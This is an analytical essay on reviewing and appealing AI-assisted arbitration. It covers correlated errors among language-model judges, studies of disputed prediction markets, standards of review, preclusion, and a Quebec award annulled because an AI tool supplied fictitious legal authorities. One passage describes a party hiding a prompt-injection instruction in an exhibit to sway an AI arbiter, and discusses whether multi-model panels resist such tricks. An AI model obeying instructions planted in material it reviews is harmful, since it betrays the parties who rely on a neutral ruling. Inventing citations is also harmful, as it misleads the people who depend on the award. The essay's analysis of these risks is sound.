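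This result depends mostly on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose instead that four cases in five are easy and the fifth is misleading, and that each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy cases but only 40% of the time on the misleading ones. Each judge is still right in 80% of cases overall.

| Panel | Independent errors | Easy and misleading cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 80% | 80% |
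| 5 judges | 94% | 86% |
| 11 judges | 99% | 85% |
| Very many judges | nearly 100% | 80% |

An appeal from 5 judges to 11 now makes the result slightly worse. Larger panels decide easy cases almost perfectly, but they are also more likely to get misleading cases wrong, and those are the cases in which a losing party with a sound complaint most needs the appeal.

Language models resemble the second column more than the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, for instance whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

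effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *φ* was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation GenLayer's first 5 validators would be worth about 2.0 independent votes, 11 would be worth 2.2, and 1,000 would be worth 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected, and this doubt would be at least as serious in a dispute over a fair division.

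The models in Kohli's panel are no longer the strongest, but better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A validator that switches to the strongest available model may be right more often but add less to the panel, because its errors may overlap more with those of the other models.

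The closest evidence to arbitration comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In its test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but no vote could identify which model was right.

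Other tests of voting panels also found little or no gain over the best single model. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote of three models beat the strongest of the three in only about 10% of the combinations it examined. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best three-judge jury scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, and letting the judges debate didn't help.

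*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that the errors of different models in a committee overlapped little enough for voting to be useful. It also notes that committees better resist prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in the material a model reads. B could plant such an instruction in an exhibit for the arbiter, but a trick that works on one model may fail on most of the others. GenLayer makes the same argument for its panels but concedes that some attacks have worked on every model. Panels also have an advantage when nobody knows which model is best for the case, because a panel usually does better than its average member.

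A tribunal might get more from a second model by sending the cases where it disagrees with the first to a person. In Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine members agreed, compared with 72% overall. But about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was still wrong, and checking for disagreement would have missed those errors.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, is a rare source of real disputes for testing models. It settles bets through a system called UMA. As with claims on Arbitrum, a proposed outcome backed by a bond becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token, weighted by their stakes.

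Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 markets that had been disputed at least once and had reached a final outcome. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model ran three times on each market, and the majority of its three answers counted as its ruling.

| Model | Agreed with final outcome | Most stable category across three runs |
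|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The second column appears to count markets on which all three runs gave the same answer. If so, rerunning Qwen Max would rarely change a ruling, and a losing party would gain little by requesting a rerun. A rerun would also rarely bring the model's answer into line with the final outcome on the 11% of markets where the two differed. GPT-4o Search Preview was more stable than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often, so consistency is a poor guide to accuracy.

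The agreement figures may overstate the models' accuracy. The only safeguard against using later information was an instruction in the prompt, so a model searching the web could have found the outcome. Wen and colleagues also give no score for a crude rule such as always answering "No", which might do well if most disputed markets end that way. In the history they present as typical, a proposal is disputed, a second proposal follows and the market is resolved. Some of the 259 markets may therefore have ended with a second proposal that nobody challenged, and those would presumably be easier.

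Even perfect agreement with UMA would not prove the models correct. In one market, people bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in an outfit that the BBC and others called a suit, according to *What to do when prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investment firm a16z crypto. The market first resolved to "Yes", but token holders disputed this, and the final answer was "No". A model that answered "Yes" would count as wrong in the study.

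Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. Four models were given the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 others, without any later news. They were right between 40% and 57% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. If this holds for other contracts, an operator can't use the terms of a deal to reserve the long challenge window or the larger panel for those likely to be disputed, and would have to wait for someone to complain.

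### People as reviewers

People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors. Human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's measure, about twice the models' figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Adding one human reviewer may therefore improve an AI ruling more than adding several models, even if the person is no more accurate than those models.

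Much of this benefit could disappear if the reviewer starts from the AI's reasoning, as the human who signs an AAA award does. A tribunal could keep the second opinion separate by having the human reviewer work out a figure from the file before seeing the arbiter's. That takes more time, which is a reason to save it for appeals that have passed a quicker check.

A human reviewer may also prefer a different rule. In the earlier example with a cap on B's receipts, A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule than under Nash's, and B does better under the relative utilitarian rule. If the firms don't know which reviewer they will get, both may have a reason to appeal a ruling that applied Nash's rule correctly. The arbitration agreement should therefore bind the reviewer to the same rule as the arbiter.

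### How wrong a ruling must be

The standard of review is how wrong a ruling must be before the reviewer changes it. US appeals courts use several standards. For example, they decide questions of law afresh but change a trial judge's findings of fact only if those are clearly erroneous.

Deciding everything afresh fixes the most errors but can also create the most. Suppose the arbiter gets 80 of 100 rulings right, every loser appeals, and a reviewer decides each case again. The reviewer is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the arbiter's. It corrects 16 of the 20 wrong rulings but reverses 16 of the 80 right ones, so 32 results change and there are still 20 errors.

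The table compares this with two narrower standards. Their reversal rates are assumptions chosen to show the trade-off. The last column shows what A would pay a fairly treated B to drop an appeal over 10 units. It assumes that a neutral party holds the machine, the delay costs A 10 and the appeal costs each side 1.

| Standard | Wrong rulings changed | Right rulings changed | Net errors removed per 100 rulings | A's payment to a fairly treated B |
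|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rehearing | 80% | 20% | 0 | 7 |
| Change only clear errors | 50% | 5% | 6 | 0 |
| Change only arithmetic slips | 15% | 0% | 3 | 0 |

Under a full rehearing, B has a 20% chance of winning 10 units even though it was treated fairly. The appeal has an expected value of 2 units, more than the 1 B would spend on it, so B's threat to appeal is credible and A pays. Under the clear-error standard, B's chance is 5% and the expected value is only 0.5, so A can ignore the threat. The clear-error standard is the best choice in this example because it removes B's leverage and still corrects half the mistakes.

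Charging for appeals can also help prevent mistaken reversals. If an appeal under the full rehearing cost the loser a total of between 2 and 8 units, only losers who had been wrongly ruled against would appeal, and the reviewer would correct 16 errors without creating any. Full rehearings are thus easier to defend when fees or bonds screen appeals well, when the reviewer is better than the arbiter, or when there is new evidence. If none of these conditions holds, the reviewer should defer to the first ruling.

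All of this assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the arbiter's. A second model that shares the arbiter's blind spots would uphold most rulings, right or wrong, whatever the standard of review. Its operator might then cite the low reversal rate as proof of the arbiter's quality, even though the rate would mainly reflect the similarity between the two models.

When the dispute is about an amount, the tribunal can write the standard as a margin, such as keeping the first ruling unless the reviewer's figure differs by more than 10 units. If both figures come from single runs of the arbiter described earlier, with a standard deviation of 5, only about 16% of appeals would change the ruling. B would still gain about 1 unit on average from appealing its bad draws, half of what it gained without the margin, because the remaining changes are large. If each hearing used the median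 of 25 runs, run-to-run variation would change only about one appealed ruling in 200, even with a margin of 5. Nearly every change would then come from something else, such as new evidence or a different reader.

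## What stays closed after a final ruling

A party that has lost its appeal, or missed the deadline for one, may try to get a better result by starting a new dispute. Preclusion (also called res judicata) prevents this in two ways. Claim preclusion bars a party from bringing the same claim again, even with arguments it didn't use the first time. Issue preclusion bars a party from rearguing a point in a later, different dispute if the first tribunal actually decided that point and had to decide it to reach its result.

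Arbitration awards can close a claim and also bind the parties to individual findings in later disputes. Under section 13 of the Federal Arbitration Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024), a court judgment confirming an award has the same force as any other judgment. US courts usually treat an unconfirmed award as closing the claim too, but they have more discretion over whether its findings bind the parties later.

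### B's outside option in the next bargain

Suppose the arbiter found outside options of 20 for A and 10 for B, and gave them 55 and 45. Claim preclusion prevents B from asking for more of that project, even if B has since thought of a good argument, such as having paid for the permits. A year later the firms ask the arbiter to divide a second project, also worth 100, and B says that its outside option is 30. The second project is a new claim, so only issue preclusion could stop B from arguing for the higher figure.

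A party's outside option can change over time. If B has found a new client, B can raise it, because the arbiter has never considered what that client would pay. But if B is relying on the same rival job as before, still available on the same terms, it can't reargue what the arbiter has already found about that job. If the arbiter found last year that the job would pay 30 and cost 20, B's outside option is still 10.

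The award may not show what the arbiter found. Equal division depends only on the difference between the two outside options, so 40 and 30 would have produced the same shares as 20 and 10. Unless the arbiter publishes its inputs, its ruling settles only that difference. If it divides the surplus by its own judgment, the ruling may not settle the difference either.

Binding findings save the firms from proving the same facts every year, but they make the first hearing matter more. An error that moves 10 units on one project would move another 50 if the same finding governed five more. The firms might then spend much more on the first hearing than the first project justifies. US courts can refuse to apply issue preclusion if the first dispute was too small to give a party good reason to litigate it fully, and they generally don't apply it to points that a party conceded. They also sometimes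 let an outsider hold a party to a finding made against it in an earlier case, so a third firm that learned of B's figure might use it against B in a separate bargain.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly would do better to write down in advance which findings carry over to later projects. A reasonable default is that findings about past events carry over, while estimates of what a party could earn elsewhere apply only to the current project.

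### Why a mistake is not enough

Legal systems generally reopen a final ruling if a party obtained it by fraud or concealment, if the decision-maker was biased or took no real part in the decision, or if the decision-maker had no authority over the dispute. They normally don't reopen it because of an honest mistake. To check whether an arbiter divided the surplus wrongly, a court would have to hear the case again, and it could make a mistake of its own. It can investigate whether the arbiter took a bribe without deciding what the right division was. Parties who choose an arbiter also accept some risk of honest error, which could favour either of them, but they don't agree to have a bribed arbiter decide their case.

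Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court must confirm an award on request unless the award has one of the defects the Act lists. Section 10 lets the court set an award aside for fraud or corruption, for evident bias, for misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Section 11 lets it correct an "evident material miscalculation of figures" and a few similar errors.

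Fraud is harder to define in a bargain than in an ordinary lawsuit. Inventing a rival client is clearly fraud. But negotiators routinely overstate the lowest offer they would accept, and the American Bar Association's model ethics rules don't ordinarily treat such claims as statements of fact. The same rules forbid lawyers to lie to a tribunal. A report to an AI arbiter is partly a negotiating position and partly evidence, so the arbitration agreement should say which reports count as statements of fact. Even then, US courts generally expect the victim to show that it couldn't have discovered the fraud during the arbitration with reasonable care. If A never asked for proof that the rival client existed, its challenge to the ruling may fail.

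### Hall Street v. Mattel

In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties who want protection from honest mistakes can't get it by using their contract to widen the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for vacating or modifying an award.

Hall Street leased a factory site in Oregon to Mattel. Tests found an industrial solvent in the well water, and the two disagreed about who should pay for the clean-up. Under their arbitration agreement, the federal trial court had to overturn any award that rested on an error of law or on facts without substantial evidence. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, reasoning that a state drinking-water law concerned human health and so was not one of the environmental laws the lease required tenants to follow. The trial judge thought this was a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street. The federal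 appeals court ordered the judge to return to the original award because it considered the clause on legal errors unenforceable.

The Supreme Court agreed about the clause. The majority pointed out that the Act's grounds all concern extreme conduct or obvious errors, and wrote that fraud and a mistake of law "are not cut from the same cloth". It also relied on the Act's instruction that courts "must" confirm awards, and on its purpose of settling disputes quickly. The majority reasoned that if parties could add a full legal appeal, arbitration might become a prelude to a lawsuit. Justice Stevens, dissenting, answered that Congress had passed the Act mainly to make courts enforce arbitration agreements, and that the majority was using it to defeat a reasonable agreement that a judge had approved.

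One side's supporters predicted that parties would abandon arbitration if their side lost, and the other's predicted that parties would abandon the courts. The majority said it didn't know who was right and that the statute's text decided the matter anyway. The dispute itself fits the majority's worry about delay, since a lawsuit that began after Mattel gave notice in 2001 was still unfinished in 2008.

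The ruling covers only the Act's fast procedure, and the Court said state law might allow wider review. According to Dykema's *The New AAA/ICDR Appellate Rules Need Careful Consideration*, Texas courts give parties more power to add grounds for review, although nobody has established how much. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* (2008) notes that the Court also didn't decide whether judges may set aside an award for "manifest disregard of the law", a ground that some courts had added to the statutory list.

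### Private appeals

Parties can still agree to an appeal within the arbitration, before the award becomes final. The American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013) let a panel, normally of three arbitrators, review material errors of law and clearly erroneous findings of fact. An appeal should take about three months. The appellant pays the panel's fees unless there is a cross-appeal, and may owe the other side's costs if it loses.

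JAMS, a competing US arbitration provider, goes further in its *Optional Arbitration Appeal Procedures* (2025). The appeal panel applies the same standard of review as a first-level appeals court, and it can reopen the record for evidence that the arbitrator wrongly excluded or that the panel's interpretation of the law makes necessary. The panel can't send the case back to the arbitrator, which avoids the back-and-forth between court and arbitrator in *Hall Street*.

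CPR, another US dispute-resolution body, deliberately allows appeals on narrower grounds in its *Appellate Arbitration Procedure*. Unless relying on the Act's own grounds, an appellant must show that the award has no appropriate legal basis or that the record clearly fails to support its facts. An appellant who fails completely normally pays the other side's legal fees. If each side spends 2 on an appeal, this rule works like a bond of 2 that the appellant forfeits to the other side.

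The table applies the Act and the AAA's appeal rules to the four errors that could each have given A 45 instead of 55.

| Error | Court under the Act | AAA appeal panel |
|---|---|---|
| B invented a client | Yes, with timely proof of fraud | No, if the proof is new |
| The arbiter missed a cost estimate | No | Yes, if clearly erroneous |
| The arbiter swapped two numbers | Yes, if the slip is evident | Only after a request for correction |
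| The arbiter used a rule the firms had not agreed on | Rarely | Probably, as an error of law |

A private appeal helps most with an overlooked estimate, which a court would not correct. Two firms could presumably agree to use the AAA's appeal rules in an AI-led case, since those rules cover awards in cases the AAA administers. But paying three human arbitrators would make little sense in most of the small disputes the AI Arbitrator handles.

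CPR also suggests ways to limit the damage from a bad award without an appeal, such as setting a range in advance. If the firms had agreed that A would get between 50 and 60, the mistaken award of 45 would have become 50, and A would have lost 5 units instead of 10.

### An award with invented citations

Courts have only begun to consider whether an arbitrator's use of AI is a ground for setting an award aside. The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a residential care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million against a public health authority. The provider's contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority first refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025.

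The provider and its association argued that the 90-day limit broke a Quebec law against shortening limitation periods by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument on April 22, 2026. In Quebec, even an error of law about a rule of public policy is not a ground for annulment unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. Another arbitrator's different conclusion on the same issue did not justify annulment either.

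But every legal authority Jeanniot had relied on was fictitious: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated the decision to an AI tool. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten names and were entitled to his own reasoning, so the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

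Invented citations are weaker evidence of delegation than the judgment suggests, because the finished award would look the same whether the arbitrator had AI make the decision or only find more authorities. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told a trade publication that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities and failed to check them. If that is true, he was careless but still made the decision himself.

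The outcome may also have been right, since Sheehan cited a genuine appeals court decision that enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. A new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again. A court that reviews only procedure can therefore annul a correct award and let an incorrect one stand. Sheehan acknowledged that the breach might not have been enough to overturn the decision in an ordinary appeal, where a court can uphold a decision because it is correct. He also said that minor uses of AI, or false citations on a less important point, might not justify annulment.

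Other countries may treat such awards differently. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that Quebec's rule closely mirrors the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. It adds that most courts applying the treaty look for a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result. According to Mayer Brown, a challenge could fail in England if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations, because English law requires "substantial injustice".

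### When the parties agreed to AI

The Quebec ruling depends on the parties getting a different procedure from the one they chose. Parties who choose the AAA's AI Arbitrator have agreed to let an AI draft the decision, so the draft does not breach the agreed procedure, but a human arbitrator would breach it by signing the draft without reading the file.

An award with no human arbitrator could fail for other reasons. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, and Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) warns that the New York Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", which a court might read as excluding machines. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* surveys guidelines from five arbitration bodies, all of which say that arbitrators must not hand the decision to AI. Two firms that want an AI alone to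 divide their surplus could instead sign a contract adopting its answer. They would then rely on contract law, which has its own exceptions for fraud and mistake.

No US court had ruled on the question when James LaPaglia, a user of Valve's gaming platform Steam, lost an AAA arbitration against the company. Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last briefs, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), his lawyers pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made in evidence, including one about horror content on the children's platform Roblox. They compared the case to one in which a court had vacated an award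 because an unqualified impostor sat on the panel and nobody could tell how much the impostor had influenced the other arbitrators.

The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was weak. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph looked machine-written, and ChatGPT said it did. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer over AI-invented citations. On December 9, 2025, the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the AI question because, as Bloomberg Government explains, the case raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 minimum for federal cases of its type. Most disputes that parties now send to AI arbiters are small, so state courts may have to develop much of the relevant law.

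### When a better model disagrees

A losing party could rerun its case on a newer model and get a more favourable answer. If the newer model is more accurate, its answer is probably closer to the right one than the ruling was. Refusing to consider that answer seems hard to defend when rerunning the case costs almost nothing.

But two models will produce different figures in nearly every case that calls for judgment. Suppose the right answer for B is 45, and the old arbiter's figure varies around it with a standard deviation of 5 and the new arbiter's with a standard deviation of 3. If their errors are independent, the two figures differ by more than 1 unit in about 86% of cases. Each difference favours one party, so almost every ruling would be open to challenge after every upgrade. With two upgrades a year, the firms could face 20 challenges over a ten-year contract.

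This would achieve little. The average error would fall from about 4 units to 2.4, but that improvement of 1.6 would only move money between the firms, whereas an appeal in the earlier two-firm example wasted 8 units. The Quebec court's treatment of the second arbitrator's opinion supports the same conclusion, since a different answer from another competent decision-maker doesn't show that anything went wrong in the first hearing.

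The firms have the least need for a right to reopen when the old model wrongly found no surplus and they lost 70 units, even though the argument for reopening sounds strongest in that case. If the project is still possible, both firms gain from a new deal and can simply agree to one.

A newer model is more useful for finding errors than as a ground for appeal. If the loser uses one to find, before the deadline, that the arbiter missed page 40 of the file, the loser can appeal over that omission. In a long contract, the firms can also agree to use newer models for future payments without reopening past payments.

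### When the operator finds a bug

A bug is a stronger ground for reopening a ruling. If the arbiter was supposed to follow a stated rule and its software did something else, the operator can calculate the correct answer. The parties accepted the risk of poor judgment, but probably not the risk of faulty code. The same bug can also affect many settlements. Suppose the arbiter swapped the two outside options whenever a report arrived in a certain file format, which happened in 400 of 10,000 settlements. Leaving all 400 alone would keep a known error that takes seconds to correct.

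Existing law may not help the losers much. Section 11 covers an evident miscalculation, but several US courts correct only errors visible on the face of the award. An award that lists the swapped figures consistently would show no such error.

The main argument against reopening is that other people have relied on the settlements. Say the bug gave B 55 instead of 45, and a bank then lent B 50 against its share. If the tribunal takes 10 back from B and B has nothing else, the bank recovers only 45 and loses 5. The tribunal could instead order B to pay A 10 after the bank has recovered its loan, but A would then get only 5. Neither A nor the bank caused the problem, but A chose the arbiter, which is a reason to protect the bank. More people can be harmed if other rulings build on the faulty one, as they can on GenLayer.

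The operator could pay A the missing 10 and let B keep its 55. Nobody would have to unwind anything, and the operator would have a reason to test its software. In this example the payments come to 4,000 units, or 0.4 for each of the 10,000 settlements, which the operator could add to its price. But an operator that must pay for every bug has a reason to hide the ones it finds. Neither party has any reason to contest a doubtful claim, because B keeps its money either way. Operators may also refuse the liability. Akin Gump points out that the AAA's arbitration rules already exclude liability for arbitrators.

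Discovering a bug shouldn't reopen every settlement the software computed. The operator should notify the affected parties, rerun their cases with only the bug fixed, and correct any result that changes by more than a modest margin. Money can usually fix a wrong division, but it is much harder to compensate firms that gave up a good project, because nobody knows what the project would have earned.

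### The record a reviewer needs

A rerun isolates the bug only if everything else stays the same. The operator therefore has to keep the exact model version and its settings, the instructions it received, the parties' reports in the form the model read them, and the random seed. If the operator has deleted the old model, a rerun on the new one will mix the effects of the bug and the upgrade. A reviewer checking for delegation needs the AI's draft and the human's edits, with the time of each. Such a record could have shown whether Jeanniot decided the Quebec case before or after consulting the tool.

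Without a record of how AI was used, only careless arbitrators are likely to get caught. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asked how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI in an award with no obvious fabrications. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* adds that the AAA's standards on AI don't explain how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be. Some records will exist anyway. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to document their use of AI for their own protection, and Akin Gump notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that help decide disputes as high-risk and requires those who deploy them to keep logs.

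There are good reasons not to give the parties the full record. Quebec law protects the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations, and model developers want to protect trade secrets. A complete log would also let every losing party base complaints on discarded drafts. If an early draft gave A 52 and the final award gave it 55, B would cite the change as evidence of error, even though revisions often improve an award. Arbitrators who expected this might stop making useful edits.

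A sealed record avoids most of these problems. When the arbiter rules, the operator gives the parties a digital fingerprint of the record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. A neutral custodian keeps the record and opens it to a reviewer only if a party alleges a specific defect, such as a bug or a missing human review. The custodian has to keep it well beyond the ordinary appeal deadline, since parties may discover fraud and bugs much later.

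### Preparing for the only hearing

If a ruling closes everything at once, the parties have to raise every argument at the first hearing. The AAA's rules for private appeals add to this pressure by barring issues and evidence that a party didn't present to the arbitrator. English law goes further, according to Mayer Brown. A party loses the right to complain about a defect if it could have discovered the defect with reasonable diligence during the arbitration and didn't object then. Checking a citation takes minutes, so a party may have to check its opponent's citations as well as its own.

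Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on how likely each argument is to matter. Suppose an argument costs *e* to prepare and turns out to matter with probability *m*. If the parties could wait and reopen the case only when it mattered, reopening would cost them an extra *R* in total. The expected cost of waiting is *m*(*e* + *R*), so preparing the argument at the start is cheaper when

*m* > *e*/(*e* + *R*).

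If preparation costs 2 and reopening costs 10, preparing an argument early is cheaper than waiting only when it has more than about a 17% chance of mattering. But a party decides by what the argument is worth to it. If it would gain 30 from an argument that mattered, then under strict closure it will prepare any argument with more than about a 7% chance of mattering. Between 7% and 17%, it would have been cheaper to wait until the argument was needed.

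If AI tools let a party prepare an argument for 0.2 instead of 2, the threshold falls to about 2%, and closing nearly everything after the first hearing becomes much easier to justify. The party would then raise any argument with a 1% chance of mattering. An AI arbiter can easily read them all, but the other side has to answer them and the human who signs the award has to understand them. A tribunal that closes everything at once may therefore need to limit how much each side can file.

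## How appeal rights change what parties tell the arbiter

Rules on closure affect how many arguments a party files, and a right to appeal can also change what the party says about its preferences and alternatives. It may make honesty safer, because an honest party can get a bad result corrected. But it may also reward a party for withholding information until the second hearing, or for making a claim at the first hearing just to create grounds for appeal.

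No experiment seems to have tested how appeal rights change what parties tell an AI arbiter. The most direct evidence comes from school admissions, where a computer assigns children to schools by a stated rule, using rankings that their families submit. In some places, families can then appeal. In *School Choice with Appeals*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) modelled how the right to appeal changes those rankings and tested the predictions in a laboratory.

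### Two ways to assign school places

Each school has priorities, an order in which it admits applicants. A family's ranking has no effect on its child's priority at any school.

Under Immediate Acceptance, every student first applies to their top choice. Each school admits the applicants with the highest priority until it is full, and these admissions are permanent. Rejected students then apply to their second choice, which may already be full of students with lower priority. Families therefore have a reason to put a safe school first.

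Deferred Acceptance keeps every admission provisional until the end. When a new student applies, the school compares them with the students it has provisionally admitted and keeps those with the highest priority. Students therefore don't lose a place at one school by applying to a more popular one first. This makes Deferred Acceptance strategy-proof, meaning no family can gain by submitting a false ranking.

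In the model, a student may appeal only to schools they ranked above the one they got. Cerrone and colleagues mainly compare two rules for deciding these appeals. Under the strict rule, an appeal succeeds only if the school admitted someone with lower priority than the appellant. Under the probabilistic rule, those appeals still succeed, and all others have a fixed chance of success, which represents a panel's discretion. Appeals are free, and a successful one adds a seat, so nobody loses a place.

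### An example with three students

The paper illustrates the effect with three students, here called Rosa, Sam and Tess, and three schools, X, Y and Z, with one place each. Rosa ranks X first, Y second and Z third. Sam ranks X first. Tess ranks Y first and Z second. Sam has priority over Rosa at X, and Rosa has priority over Tess at Y.

Suppose all three rank honestly under Immediate Acceptance. Sam gets X and Tess gets Y in the first round. X rejects Rosa, and Y is already full, so she ends up at Z. If Rosa had ranked Y, her second choice, first, she would have got it, and Tess would have gone to Z.

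With strict appeals, Rosa can rank the schools honestly, end up at Z and appeal to Y. She wins because she has priority over Tess. Y then admits them both, and the place at Z stays empty. Rosa can't do better by lying, because Sam has priority at the only school she likes more than Y.

| | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate Acceptance, honest rankings | Z | X | Y |
| Immediate Acceptance, Rosa puts Y first | Y | X | Z |
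| Immediate Acceptance, honest rankings and a strict appeal | Y | X | Y |
| Deferred Acceptance, honest rankings | Y | X | Z |

### What the theory shows

Cerrone and colleagues prove that strict appeals make Immediate Acceptance less open to manipulation in general. A student who could get a school by submitting a false ranking and then appealing could also get it by ranking it first, without any appeal. Appeals therefore create no new ways to gain by lying and remove some old ones, such as Rosa's. Others remain, so Immediate Acceptance is still not strategy-proof.

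Strict appeals have no effect on Deferred Acceptance, because it never rejects a student in favour of somebody with lower priority. No strict appeal can succeed, so families have the same reason to be honest as they would without appeals. Honesty also remains the best strategy under the probabilistic rule, because an honest student applies to every school they prefer to the one they get, and so has a chance of winning an appeal at each of them.

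Cerrone and colleagues' other main result is that strict appeals can make Immediate Acceptance better for students than Deferred Acceptance. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez had earlier proved that in every Nash equilibrium of Immediate Acceptance, each student does no better than under Deferred Acceptance with honest rankings. A Nash equilibrium here is a set of rankings that no student could improve on by changing only their own. Cerrone and colleagues prove that Immediate Acceptance with strict appeals always has at least one equilibrium in which every student does at least as well as under honest Deferred Acceptance, and if the two outcomes differ, at least one student does better. In the example, honest rankings are such an equilibrium, in which Tess gets Y instead of Z and the others do equally well.

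The theorem doesn't cover every equilibrium. For instance, there is also an equilibrium in which Rosa puts Y first, since she can't get X whatever she does and Tess can't win Y from her on appeal. The outcome is then the same as under Deferred Acceptance, so appeals bring no advantage over it. Rosa gets Y whether she ranks honestly or puts Y first, so she has no reason of her own to choose the honest ranking, which helps Tess. If appealing took her even a little effort, she would do better to put Y first.

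The comparison also favours Immediate Acceptance in one respect. Tess gains because the appeal lets Y take two students, whereas Y can take only one under Deferred Acceptance.

### The experiment

The experiment had 1,022 participants in 59 separate groups. In each round, seven people competed for six places at three schools. They earned 15 points for their first choice, 10 for their second, 5 for their third and nothing if they got no place. Everyone knew the preferences and priorities of all seven roles but not the rankings that the others submitted. Each group played ten rounds under one of six conditions, which paired each of the two assignment systems with no appeals, strict appeals or probabilistic appeals. In the probabilistic condition, an appeal without a priority claim had a 10% chance of success. Appealing was free, but participants had to complete a short typing task to do it.

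| Share of rankings that were honest | No appeals | Strict appeals | Probabilistic appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate Acceptance | 28% | 39% | 39% |
| Deferred Acceptance | 29% | 32% | 33% |

With appeals, honesty rose by about 11 percentage points under Immediate Acceptance and by 3 to 4 points under Deferred Acceptance, as the theory predicts. When Cerrone and colleagues treated each group as a single observation, the rise under Immediate Acceptance was statistically significant for probabilistic appeals (*p* = 0.006), but the similar rise for strict appeals was not (*p* = 0.122).

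Most participants submitted false rankings even under Deferred Acceptance, where lying can't help. About 92% of those false rankings made no difference to the person's assignment, and the rest made it worse. Under Immediate Acceptance, almost two-thirds of false rankings changed the assignment, and about 60% of those changes were for the worse. People playing for small sums are evidently bad at this kind of manipulation. Firms with more at stake and software to search for profitable lies might be much better at it.

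Strict appeals also improved the results under Immediate Acceptance. The average rank of participants' schools on their own lists, where 1 is the first choice and 4 means no place, improved from 2.33 to 2.06. Under Deferred Acceptance, the average stayed at 2.74. Immediate Acceptance was already ahead without appeals, so appeals widened its lead in the experiment and did not produce the reversal that is possible in theory.

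Of the total gain of 0.27 places, 0.16 (about 60%) appeared in the first assignment, before anybody had decided an appeal, and 0.11 came from successful appeals. No appeal had yet added a seat at the first stage, so the gain there must come from differences in the rankings people submitted, apart from chance differences between groups. This split doesn't measure how much each cause would have contributed alone, because the appeals people could file depended on the rankings they had submitted.

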